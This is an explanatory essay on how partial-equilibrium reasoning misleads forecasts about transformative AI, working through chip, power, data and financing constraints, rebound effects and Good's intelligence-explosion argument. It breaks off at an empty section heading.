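# Partial-equilibrium reasoning errors in arguments about transformative AI

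## What partial-equilibrium reasoning is and when it goes wrong

Partial-equilibrium reasoning means working out an effect in one market or domain while treating everything else as unchanged. For example, an analyst might estimate how a tariff changes the price of imported wine while assuming that the price of domestic wine and people's incomes stay the same. General-equilibrium reasoning works out prices and quantities in all markets together, because each can affect the others. In general equilibrium, every market clears, meaning that buyers want to buy exactly as much as sellers want to sell at the going price. Economists routinely use both approaches, and partial-equilibrium reasoning, which is simpler, is often good enough.

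The difference between partial- and general-equilibrium reasoning matters for transformative AI, meaning AI whose effects on the economy and society would be comparable to those of the industrial revolution. Many forecasts and warnings about such AI start from one effect, such as more computing power or stronger cyberattacks, and trace its consequences far ahead while holding prices, supplies, rivals, defenders and governments as they are today. But an effect large enough to count as transformative would change most of those things. Those changes can shrink, enlarge or reverse the first effect, and general principles alone rarely determine which.

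The two approaches date from the late nineteenth century. Alfred Marshall, in England, studied one market at a time and held other influences constant, an assumption known as *ceteris paribus*, "other things being equal". He compared this to impounding "those disturbing causes, whose wanderings happen to be inconvenient", which the economist would later release step by step (The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics, 2008). Léon Walras, a French economist at Lausanne, instead wrote simultaneous equations for a whole economy and, according to Econlib's *Leon Walras*, argued that they had a solution because there were as many equations as unknowns. To show how markets might reach that solution, he imagined a process of trial and error in which someone calls out a price, people state how much they would buy or sell, and the price changes until the two amounts match. This works only if nobody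 trades before then, which is unrealistic. John Hicks later held that Marshall and Walras differed in scope but were otherwise much alike. Donzelli, in *Marshall vs. Walras on Equilibrium and Disequilibrium*, disputes this and finds a trade-off between how observable the path to equilibrium is and how general the idea of equilibrium is.

### Prices, elasticities and the market for chips

A single buyer can usually treat the market price as given, because its purchases are too small a share of the market to change the price. Economists call such a buyer a price-taker. A start-up that wants 30 percent more AI chips can probably get them at close to the current price. But if all buyers want 30 percent more at once, the price will rise until enough makers produce more and enough buyers settle for less.

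How far it rises depends on elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a one percent change in another, other inputs held fixed. Suppose that the elasticity of chip supply is 0.5, so that a price one percent higher brings out half a percent more chips, and that the elasticity of demand is 1, so that the same price rise makes buyers want one percent fewer. Write d for the percentage by which demand would grow at constant prices, p for the percentage change in price, q for the percentage change in quantity, and S and D for the elasticities of supply and demand. Buyers want q = d − D × p. Sellers offer q = S × p. Setting the two equal gives

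p = d / (S + D)

q = S × d / (S + D)

With d at 30, the price rises by 30 / 1.5 = 20 percent and the quantity by 0.5 × 20 = 10 percent. A forecaster who held the price constant would have predicted that the number of chips would grow by 30 percent, three times as much. The formula is a linear approximation; with constant elasticities, the exact figures are about 19 and 9 percent. Spending on chips still rises by about 30 percent, so anyone who tracks the boom in dollars may mistake that increase for growth in the number of chips.

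The answer is sensitive to the supply elasticity. If the elasticity is 3 instead of 0.5, the quantity rises by 22.5 percent and the price by only 7.5 percent. If it is zero, only the price rises.

This calculation is still partial because it allows only the price of chips to adjust. If chip makers who expand also bid up engineers' wages and the price of equipment, supply will respond less than an elasticity of 0.5 suggests. Economists call an elasticity that includes the effects through all other variables a total elasticity. If the higher costs reduced the effective supply elasticity to 0.25, the quantity would rise by 6 percent and the price by 24 percent.

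The assumption of price-taking can fail for sellers too. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models the producer of AI as a monopolist large enough to move wages across the economy. A price-taking firm would hire another specialist whenever the extra AI output was worth more than the specialist's wage. The monopolist also considers how the extra hiring changes the wage of every specialist it already employs, and how the extra output changes the price of all the AI it sells. In the model, that price is tied to the wage of the workers whom AI can replace. Treating such a firm as a price-taker would misstate how much AI it chooses to produce.

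### Substitutes, complements and bottlenecks

Much of the disagreement about AI and the economy depends on another elasticity, the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), which measures how easily one input or task can replace another. It is the percentage change in the ratio in which firms use two inputs when their relative price changes by one percent. The inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. When they are complements, the scarce one limits output.

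Take an economy with two kinds of task: X, which AI can do, and Z, which only people can do. Start both at 1, give them equal weight, and combine them with the formula that growth economists commonly use:

Y = [½ X^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ Z^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Output Y also starts at 1. Suppose AI multiplies X by a hundred while Z stays the same. If σ is 2, output rises about thirtyfold. If σ is 1 (where the formula becomes the square root of X times Z), it rises tenfold. If σ is 0.5, output does not quite double, and no further increase in X can raise it above 2. Z is then a bottleneck, a scarce complement that limits output however abundant the other inputs become.

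The technology improved by the same amount in all three cases. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026), which reviews growth models applied to AI, accordingly calls their output paths "radically assumption-sensitive". Acemoglu (2010), in *Theory, General Equilibrium and Political Economy in Development Economics*, sees little reason to believe that any elasticity like σ is truly constant. A value estimated from small past changes may not hold for a very large one.

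### From one firm to the whole economy

The fallacy of composition is inferring that what is true of one member of a group must be true of the group. In economics it usually means reasoning from a firm to the economy. Acemoglu gives the example of credit in poor countries. Surveys of small businesses show that many would expand if they could borrow more, and researchers who compare firms with and without access to loans may find that the borrowers grow substantially. But some of that growth may come from taking customers from firms that could not borrow. When a government extends credit to nearly everyone, few such firms remain, and total output may rise much less than the comparison suggested, or not at all.

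*We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* (2026), an essay in the economics newsletter Economic Forces, finds the same leap in a widely read scenario of an AI-driven economic crisis in 2028. The scenario moves from trouble at particular software companies to a collapse of the whole economy.

There is a similar gap between what an AI system can do and how much it changes the economy. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) takes the organisation as its unit of analysis and models people and AI agents sorting themselves into firms that compete under supply and demand. It distinguishes competence, meaning ability in a domain such as writing or robotics, from coordination, meaning the abilities that let agents work better with each other. In the model, rapid gains in capability can coincide with little economic transformation. This theoretical result does not establish how large the effects of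 AI will be, but it does imply that forecasting them takes more than a list of capabilities.

### How large the error can be: tuition subsidies

Economists encountered this problem long before AI. In *General-Equilibrium Treatment Effects*, Heckman, Lochner and Taber (1998) examined how a national tuition subsidy would affect college attendance in the United States. Economists had usually measured how enrolment varied between people who faced different fees in different places, then applied that response to the whole country. This assumes that a subsidy's effect on one student does not depend on how many others receive it. But if a national subsidy produces many more graduates, the wage advantage of a degree shrinks, which weakens the incentive to attend college.

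To capture this, the three economists built a model in which workers with different schooling supply different skills, and the wage for each skill depends on how many people have it. They fitted the model to the United States of the mid-1980s and simulated a $500 increase in the subsidy, paid for by a proportional tax. College attendance rose by 5.3 percent when the wage for each skill was held fixed, but by 0.46 percent, less than a tenth as much, when wages could adjust. With fixed wages, 2.37 percent of the whole population moved into college, whereas with adjusting wages 0.24 percent moved in and 0.03 percent moved out.

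They also simulated a very large subsidy of $5,000 to see who else the policy would affect. People who would skip college either way don't receive the subsidy, but their skills become scarcer, which raises their lifetime earnings by about $9,500 in 1995 dollars. The taxes that fund the subsidy offset that gain almost exactly. People who would attend either way earn less and pay more tax, but the subsidy still leaves them about $400 better off over a lifetime. A researcher comparing students with non-students would therefore have no unaffected group to use as a baseline.

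These figures come from simulations and depend on how the model relates wages to the supply of each skill. Heckman and colleagues report that the gap between the two answers remained large under different tax schedules and when tuition costs rose with enrolment. Acemoglu also cites direct evidence for the mechanism from Joshua Angrist's work on the Palestinian territories, where large school-building programmes sharply reduced the extra pay that skilled workers received.

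### When holding things fixed is sound

When a sector or policy is small relative to the markets it draws on, prices elsewhere barely move, so the partial answer is close to the full one. In the tuition model, for example, people exactly undecided between college and work had the same earnings gain from a degree whether or not wages could adjust, because there are too few of them to shift anyone's wages. Similarly, if one town offered its residents $500, the response would be roughly what the usual method predicts.

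Partial-equilibrium reasoning is also safer over a short horizon, because slow responses have not yet begun. Marshall's example was a cattle disease that makes meat scarce for a year or two, so that people buy fish instead. Over that period, the price of fish rises, and an economist can ignore the training of new fishermen and ask only how many sailors and old boats will return to fishing. If the new taste lasts for a generation, more people learn the trade, and boatbuilding becomes cheaper as it grows. The price of fish may then end up lower than it started, unless the sea runs short of fish. The horizon therefore determines what an analyst may hold fixed. Over a few months, it is reasonable to assume a fixed number of chip factories but not a fixed price of chips, because new factories cannot open in time to meet a rise in demand.

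Partial analysis is also adequate, even for a sizeable change over a long period, when the omitted responses are weak. In practice, the analyst has to decide how far beyond the directly affected market to look. The US Environmental Protection Agency's guidelines for economic analyses (EPA, 2024) describe a sequence of methods for estimating what a regulation costs society. The simplest adds up what the regulated firms spend to comply. A partial-equilibrium approach adds the responses of supply and demand in the regulated sector, and can extend to a few related markets, such as those for suppliers and substitutes. The guidelines treat regulations with broader economy-wide impacts as a separate case, and transformative AI would, by definition, have impacts of that kind.

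### An offset, an amplifier or the wrong sign

Large changes cause further changes that alter their overall effect. Acemoglu distinguishes changes in the prices and productivity of inputs, changes in technology, and changes in the mix of firms and products. Theory suggests that price changes and shifts in the mix tend to offset or even reverse the partial-equilibrium effect, while changes in technology may dampen or magnify it.

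The partial answers in the tuition and credit examples are too large because they leave out an offset, whereas leaving out an amplifier makes the answer too small. Suppose a tariff initially raises the price of imported wine by 10 percent. Some buyers switch to domestic wine and push up its price, which sends a few of them back to imports and raises the import price again. This is a feedback loop, a chain of effects that returns to its starting variable and either strengthens or dampens the first change. If each round adds 0.3 times the one before, the total is 10 + 3 + 0.9 + ..., which equals 10 / (1 − 0.3), or about 14 percent. The general formula is the first effect divided by (1 − r), where r is the ratio of each round's effect to the one before. A negative r dampens the first change, so with r = −0.5 the 10 percent increase becomes about 6.7 percent. As r approaches 1, the total grows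 without limit. At 1 or above, the formula no longer applies, because the change keeps growing until something outside the loop stops it.

Economic Forces accepts that feedback sometimes reinforces a change but treats dampening as the default, so a forecaster needs a specific reason to assume otherwise. That is reasonable for ordinary markets, where a higher price discourages buyers. It is less reliable for technology and politics, where Acemoglu finds responses in both directions. For example, Atlantic trade may have done more for Europe's long-run growth by shifting political power towards more participatory governments than it did directly.

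A partial-equilibrium answer can also have the wrong sign. Many studies of individuals show that healthier people are more productive, which suggests that longer lives should raise a country's income per head. Acemoglu and Simon Johnson tested this with the medical advances that spread around the world after 1940. Countries with high initial death rates from 15 infectious diseases stood to gain most from the new drugs and public health measures, so they used those death rates to separate the effect of longer life from other causes of growth. The effect on income per head appeared to be negative, probably because populations grew very fast and land and capital did not keep pace. Acemoglu adds that the estimates are large and come from one unusual episode, and that Hoyt Bleakley's study of illness rather than deaths reached different results.

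Accounting for only one response can lead to the same kind of mistake. The supply of college-educated workers in the United States grew quickly from the late 1960s. With technology unchanged, their wage advantage should have fallen, as in the tuition model. Instead, it rose sharply from the late 1970s. Acemoglu argues that the abundance of skilled workers encouraged the development of technologies that used them. If he is right, an economist who had corrected a fixed-wage forecast by letting wages adjust, but still held technology fixed, would have predicted a change in the wrong direction.

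### Four questions for any argument

Authors often don't say what they have held fixed, and using a formal model doesn't guarantee that they have chosen well. Acemoglu imagines a country where the number of school places limits how much schooling people get. In the data, people with lower costs would stay in school longer, and an economist could derive that pattern from a theory of individual choice. But a subsidy for everyone would not increase total schooling until somebody built more schools.

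An analysis of who would respond to a change should include rivals, governments and anyone who stands to lose, as well as buyers and sellers. In December 1971 Ghana's prime minister, Kofi Busia, agreed with the International Monetary Fund to a massive devaluation of the currency, which Acemoglu considers good economics. But controls on prices and exchange rates were part of the patronage network that kept politicians in power. Within days the army had overthrown Busia and reversed the devaluation.

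Pointing out a plausible reaction corrects a forecast only if the size of the reaction is estimated too. In the chip market above, the 30 percent forecast falls to 25 percent if the supply elasticity is 5, and to 3 percent if it is about 0.11. "The economy will adjust" is true in both cases, so it doesn't help a reader choose between them.

How much a response softens the first effect depends partly on how quickly it comes. New factories, laws and skills may arrive too late to soften a sudden change, even if they would eventually cancel it. People can also react before a change if they see it coming. When Heckman and colleagues assumed that students foresee the fall in graduate wages, the subsidy had very little effect on enrolment, even in the short run. When they assumed that students expect current wages to last, the initial rise in enrolment was much closer to what the fixed-wage calculation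 predicts.

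## Extrapolating compute against limits on chips, power, data and money

Many forecasts of AI progress extrapolate compute, the computing power used to train, test and run AI systems. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the compute behind the most notable models has grown by a factor of 4.1 a year since 2010. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates a factor of about 5 a year for frontier language models since 2020. If compute continued to grow by a factor of 4 a year, the largest training run five years from now would use about a thousand times as much as today's largest.

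Extrapolating compute growth assumes that everything compute depends on will grow fast enough, at prices developers can pay. The compute in a training run depends on the number of chips, the speed of each chip and how long they run. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) reports that chips have become about 1.6 times faster each year since 2015. If runs get no longer, quadrupling compute each year therefore takes about 2.5 times as many chips each year. Computation per watt and computation per dollar each improve by roughly a third a year, so power and spending have to triple each year. Training compute is roughly proportional to the size of the model multiplied by the amount of text data it learns from, so if developers keep those two in proportion, quadrupling compute means doubling both.

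| What must grow | Each year | Over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 4 times | about 1,000 times |
| Chips | 2.5 times | about 100 times |
| Electric power | 3 times | about 240 times |
| Spending on hardware | 3 times | about 240 times |
| Training data | 2 times | 32 times |

Developers have some ways to lower these requirements. For years they moved to less precise numbers so that the same chip could do more operations, though Epoch AI finds that most of the easy gains were gone by 2025. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, reports that the power needed to train a frontier model has only about doubled each year.

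### Chips

An AI chip combines logic dies, which do the calculations, with high-bandwidth memory, and a manufacturer has to package the two together. These inputs are complements, so chip output grows only as fast as the scarcest of them. Packaging was the tightest constraint in 2023, according to *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a study by the Washington think tank CNAS. By 2026, logic dies and memory were limiting production instead.

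AI companies have obtained more chips partly by outbidding other industries for the same factories. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips took more than 90 percent of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic dies. Buyers who take 12 percent of a product's supply can increase their purchases much faster than supply grows, but buyers who already take 90 percent can't, so their extra demand mostly raises the price. Some memory prices rose more than 600 percent in 2025, and CNAS cites analysts who expect the shortage to shrink the personal computer market by 11 percent and the smartphone market by 13 percent in 2026. Memory's share of the component cost of AI chips has risen from 52 to 63 percent since early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

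A new chip factory takes two to four years to build, so chip supply in 2026 depends largely on what manufacturers decided a few years earlier, when they were wary of expanding. During the pandemic, customers had ordered the same chips twice to be sure of getting them, and manufacturers who expanded to fill those orders were left with idle capacity and large losses. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes about 90 percent of the most advanced chips, and the main memory makers spent less on new capacity in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, although the AI boom had already begun. They are now spending much more. TSMC alone plans to invest up to $56 billion in 2026, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?*. TSMC's chief executive expects supply to meet demand only in 2027, and the head of the memory maker SK Hynix has said that the memory shortage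 could last until 2030.

Supply is still growing very quickly by the standards of any other industry. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing capacity added each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. That is well below 4 times a year, and down from roughly 6 times in 2023.

### Power and data

OpenAI's data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Ostrovsky calculates that AI data centres in the United States could demand 100 gigawatts by 2030 if recent trends continue. All US industry used an average of 120 gigawatts in 2025, and the country's power generation has not grown for decades. Large US power plants have typically taken two to six years to build.

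CNAS considers power the most common constraint on AI in 2024 and 2025. It also points out that the constraints affect each other. A company that expects to run short of power orders fewer chips, and chip makers then see less reason to expand, which can help cause a chip shortage later.

Even the direction of data centres' effect on electricity prices is uncertain. New data centres raise prices if a utility has to build power lines and plants for them and spreads the cost over all its customers. They can lower prices if the grid has spare capacity, because the utility then spreads its existing costs over more sales. Ostrovsky cites a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study in which growth in a state's electricity use was associated with lower average retail prices. But in the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, wholesale prices rose 76 percent in the year to early 2026, and an independent monitor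 attributed up to a quarter of the rise to data centres. Other analysts blame the grid operator's forecasts more than the data centres.

Data is a different kind of limit, because building more factories does not increase the supply of human writing. People do not produce twice as much good text every year, so a developer who keeps doubling the training set will eventually use up what exists. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), names shortages of data and energy as plausible reasons for progress to slow or plateau before 2030.

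### Money

Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs about $38 billion up front. The hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centres, spent $156.1 billion on capital investment in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), and projections for 2027 exceed $1 trillion. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, they are on course to invest more than their operations bring in by the third quarter of 2026. After that, growth in their investment depends on savings and outside funding.

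The Information reports that executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, three specialist cloud companies, said on a panel that capital is already the main bottleneck. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion from the case of Anthropic, which announced a $50 billion building programme when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Lenders provided nearly $50 billion of debt for the programme, much of it before Anthropic's revenue surged in 2026.

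The terms of the debt help to reconcile the two views. Broadcom, which profits from the chips involved, promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stopped paying. Lenders accepted 5.75 percent interest on the largest part of that debt, but wanted 8.5 percent on another $4.5 billion that had no such promise and ranked behind the rest for repayment. Credit is plentiful for a borrower with a rich supplier to back its debt, but a small cloud company may not have one.

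The chips serve as collateral, but Anthropic would be most likely to default if demand for AI fell, and the resale price of AI chips would then fall too. A lender that valued the chips at today's prices would be making a partial-equilibrium error.

### Lead times

Each increase in scale takes longer to deliver than the last. In *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025), Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimated how long a developer must wait between planning an expansion and using it.

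| What the developer has to do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Have an existing fab upgraded | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Have a new advanced fab built | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

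On these figures, every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to lead times. Edelman and Ho argue that investors who are unsure of the returns will expand in steps, waiting to see what each step earns, so longer lead times slow the whole expansion. At the time, OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2-fold a year. If that growth continued, it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but lengthening lead times would delay this to about 2035.

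Investors have since taken more risk than this argument assumed. They lent to Anthropic before the returns were visible, and OpenAI planned to put $50 billion into compute in 2026, three times its 2025 total, according to testimony by its president. Companies can also build data centres quickly, as xAI did when it finished its first Colossus data centre in 122 days. But the shortage in 2026 was of fabs, which nobody has found a way to build that fast.

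### When the largest developers run out of room

A developer's training runs can grow faster than its stock of chips if it moves chips from other work to training, and its stock can grow faster than the world's if it takes chips from other users. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) examines how long developers' stocks can keep growing faster than the world's. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used 15 to 20 percent of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute had roughly quadrupled in each of the previous two years, while the world's stock tripled in 2025.

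Suppose two developers hold 20 percent of the total and grow 4 times a year while the total grows 3 times. Their share after t years is

share = 20% × (4/3)^t

The buyers' share of total supply doubles in about two and a half years, reaches about 80 percent in five, and would pass 100 percent some seven months later. Well before then, growth in their purchases has to fall towards growth in total supply, however much they are willing to pay.

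The date is sensitive to both growth rates. If the total grows 2.5 times a year, in line with the October 2026 figure for new capacity, the two developers reach 80 percent in about three years. The limit also comes sooner if more developers are counted. Epoch AI's later estimates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) add up to the equivalent of about 6.1 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, against perhaps 16 million in operation worldwide. If all five quadrupled their compute every year while the worldwide total tripled, they would need the entire total in under three and a half years.

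Total supply might speed up instead, since demand from developers encourages chip makers to expand. But Epoch AI calculates that sustaining fourfold annual growth would then require investment in AI to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Even if investment only doubled each year, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030, around 7 percent of current annual world output. Epoch AI considers that feasible only if AI has begun to accelerate economic growth dramatically. Without that acceleration, it still expects progress to continue, because even constant investment would keep adding chips for years, and each new generation of chips would be better than the last.

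Rising prices suggest that AI chips are already scarce. The hourly cost of renting one rose about 30 percent in the first months of 2026. Older chips normally become cheaper to rent as better ones arrive, but CNAS finds that an H100, a chip from 2023, costs more to rent than it did several years ago. Higher prices also move chips between users. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent its whole Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic, a competitor, for up to $15 billion a year.

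Anthropic's compute spending is quadrupling each year and OpenAI's is tripling, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, but part of that growth reflects higher prices. If a company's spending triples while the price of compute rises by 30 percent, it gets only 2.3 times as much compute.

Demand from AI users is harder to measure. Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla, in Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), estimate that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size grows by a factor of 3.4 a year. Demand for tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, seems to grow by a factor of about 10 a year at current prices. Emberson and Sevilla expect the best models to become more expensive and everyday users to move to smaller ones.

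Much of their evidence for demand, however, is the number of tokens that companies actually processed. Processing tokens requires capacity, so tenfold growth must have drawn on idle chips or on models that need less compute per token. More efficient systems certainly contribute. By Epoch AI's measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its compute grew 2.6-fold.

### What slower compute growth would do to capabilities

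*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how far a slowdown in compute growth would delay AI's abilities. It measures those abilities using the time horizon developed by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. An AI agent's time horizon is how long a person takes to do the software tasks that the agent can complete half the time. Time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Anyone who extends that trend assumes, usually implicitly, that compute will keep growing as it did in those years.

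In the study's model, the time horizon Y depends on training compute C multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms A. Algorithms improve when researchers run experiments, which use compute E:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here λ measures how much experiments help and β how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If E grows steadily, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. When training and experimental compute both grow at rate g, it follows that

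growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g

where γ is the elasticity of the time horizon with respect to training compute, with algorithms held fixed. Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. The total elasticity, which includes the effect of compute on algorithms, is then about 0.89. Ten times the training compute alone lengthens the time horizon 2.8 times. Ten times as much compute for experiments as well, once algorithms have caught up, lengthens it nearly 8 times. The same formula works in reverse, so if compute growth halves, the time horizon doubles every 14 months instead of every seven.

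The formula requires γ to stay constant as compute grows. To check this, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, because the algorithms are nearly the same within each family. On logarithmic scales, a single slope for all 30 data points explained 91 percent of the variation within the groups, and 95 percent after an adjustment for how efficiently developers had trained each model. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider this result decisive, because the comparison covers only two families and the gains seem to level off slightly at the top.

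The forecast uses OpenAI's own 2025 projection of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. Under this projection, AI agents reach a 50 percent success rate on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029, and an 80 percent success rate seven years later than the simple trend implies. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them falls in the period of slow compute growth. Allowing γ to decline, as the levelling-off suggests it might, lengthens the delay for week-long tasks from two years to seven. Adding human researchers as a second input makes little difference, since halving compute growth then reduces the growth of the time horizon by about 45 percent instead of 50.

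These delays are large, but they depend on the study's assumed compute path. One company's plans from 2025 can change quickly with its revenue and the price of chips. The main model also assumes that algorithmic progress depends so heavily on compute for experiments that extra research labour, human or AI, cannot speed it up by itself.

### Data walls and power walls

Some sceptics argue that AI is about to hit a "data wall" or a "power wall". An input can run short, but these sceptics often assume that nothing can replace it, which means setting the elasticity of substitution between that input and all others close to zero.

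The Llama models give a rough idea of what happens when data really is fixed. Meta trained versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) on the same body of text, so compute grew about fiftyfold with no increase in data. Performance kept improving, but the gains shrank at the largest size, and Whitfill and colleagues suggest the fixed data may be one reason. On this evidence, a shortage of text reduces the gains from extra compute well before it eliminates them.

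Developers can also get more from the text they have by removing poor material and training on the best of it several times, though the model learns less from each further pass. And they can train on synthetic data, which AI models generate. This works best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result. A model attempts many problems, a program discards the wrong answers, and the developer trains the next model on the rest. Without a reliable check, as in much of history or law, one model's mistakes can pass unnoticed into the next.

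Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training and from letting models use more computing power while they work on an answer. An estimate of the data wall that counts only human text leaves out these gains. But these methods replace text with compute, so they ease the data shortage and increase the demand for chips.

People extrapolating compute often treat the electricity available from the grid as a fixed limit. But developers who could not get a grid connection have built gas turbines on site. They could also split a training run between data centres linked by fibre-optic cable. That may become necessary, because frontier training could need 10 gigawatts by 2030 and the largest US power plant generates about 7. According to Ostrovsky, data centres could free 76 gigawatts of grid capacity by cutting 0.25 percent of their yearly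 consumption, all at peak times, though operators have yet to solve the technical problems of shutting them down mid-task.

AI companies can also outbid most other users of electricity. A one-gigawatt data centre that costs $38 billion to build has operating costs of about $0.9 billion a year. Even if electricity made up all of those operating costs and its price doubled, the extra expense each year would be about 2 percent of the cost of building the data centre. An owner would pay that rather than leave billions of dollars' worth of chips idle.

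Ostrovsky concludes that US electricity supply will probably keep up. The main bottleneck shifted from power to chips in 2026, which fits that conclusion but may show only that chips became scarcer. Substitution can also harm other people. In Memphis, nitrogen dioxide levels rose sharply in neighbourhoods near xAI's turbines, which reportedly lacked pollution controls.

### Efficiency and rebound

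Another common argument is that more efficient chips and models will solve the problem, because each task will need less hardware and electricity. This assumes that people won't use AI more as it gets cheaper. Extra use caused by greater efficiency is called rebound.

Its size depends on the elasticity of demand. If that elasticity is constant at e, the amount of a service that people use is proportional to P^(−e), where P is its price. Halving the price therefore multiplies use by 2^e. Suppose the price halved because each unit of the service now takes half as much of some resource. Total use of the resource changes by a factor of

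2^e × ½ = 2^(e−1)

When e is 0.5, people use 41 percent more of the service but 29 percent less of the resource. When e is 1, use of the resource doesn't change. When e is 1.5, use of the service rises to 2.8 times its original level, and use of the resource rises by 41 percent. Greater efficiency increases total use of the resource only if e is above 1. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal.

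Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes AI as a classic case, since the cost of compute is falling while total spending keeps climbing. Similarly, chips do more work per watt every year, yet AI's total power use still rises. But these facts alone don't determine the value of e, because use can rise either in response to lower prices or because people want more at any price. ChatGPT grew from 50 million weekly users in 2023 to about a billion in June 2026, while the models behind it became far more capable. Much of that growth would probably have occurred at constant prices, in which case efficiency may have kept power use lower than it would otherwise have been.

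The formula also assumes that price falls in proportion to resource use, but electricity accounts for only a small part of the price of AI compute. If the owner of the one-gigawatt data centre spreads the building cost over five years, all operating costs, including electricity, make up about a tenth of the yearly total. Halving the electricity needed per calculation would then lower the price of compute by 5 percent at most. Even with e at 1.5, use would grow by about 8 percent, and electricity consumption would fall by 46 percent. Large rebounds come from improvements that make the whole service cheaper, such as a faster chip at the same price or a smaller model that does the same work.

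If fabs can't make more chips, the rebound from better software changes what each chip earns instead of how many are in use. Suppose software lets every chip do twice as much work. For people to buy twice as much of that work, its price has to fall by a factor of 2^(1/e), where e is the price elasticity of demand. Each chip now does twice the work at the lower price, so its rental value changes by a factor of 2^(1−1/e), which is a 26 percent rise if e is 1.5. A developer that expected its more efficient model to halve its costs would find that chips had become more expensive, because its competitors had become more efficient too.

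### Electricity forecasts in 1999 and today

In 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrongly predicted in *Forbes* that computers and the internet would use half of US electricity within about a decade. US electricity demand barely grew in the following decades, and in mid-2026 AI still used only a few percent of the country's power, less than lighting.

Jonathan Koomey, an energy researcher then at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, and colleagues showed that the forecast started from figures for the internet's electricity use that were several times too high. The forecast also didn't account for how much the equipment would change. Laptops and flat screens replaced desktop computers and bulky monitors, and data-centre operators learned to get more work out of each server.

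This failure differs from the case of AI, though people now cite it against forecasts of AI's electricity use. Huber and Mills misjudged how much power computers were already using, whereas OpenAI has disclosed its power capacity for three successive years, and that capacity tripled each year. Efficiency gains once nearly offset the growth of computing, but they have not come close to offsetting the growth of AI. Even so, Koomey and Masanet judge in *Understanding AI Energy Use* that many recent assessments of AI's effects lack rigour, and that research on how AI interacts with the wider energy system and economy is at an early stage.

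Forecasts of AI's power demand disagree widely. Our World in Data describes a scenario in which data centres use 3 percent of the world's electricity in 2030, with AI accounting for about half of that. Since the world uses a little over 30,000 terawatt-hours a year, AI's share would average around 50 gigawatts. Ostrovsky's extrapolation gives 100 gigawatts for the United States alone. Part of the gap arises because data centres don't always run at full capacity. Much of the rest depends on whether AI's demand for power keeps doubling every year until 2030, which depends on how many chips the fabs can make and how long investors will keep paying for them.

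## AI that speeds up AI research

In their forecasts of a compute slowdown, Whitfill and colleagues assume that extra researchers, human or AI, cannot speed up algorithmic progress by themselves. A 1965 argument by the British mathematician I. J. Good assumes that they can, without limit. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good imagined a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity, including designing machines. It could therefore design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

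People still make this inference. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) calculates that if a recent speed-up at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes such scenarios mathematically as hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises with the quantity that is growing, so that the quantity reaches infinity in finite time. It adds that in finite natural systems, frictions usually produce an S-shaped curve long before that.

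Good's argument assumes that the designer improves while everything else about the work stays constant. New ideas may become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Testing an idea takes compute, and a smarter machine with the same chips can't run many more experiments. Training a better model may also take data that nobody has yet collected. If the work becomes harder faster than the machines become better at it, each improvement will take longer than the last, even though every machine is better than the one that designed it.

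### How strong the loop has to be

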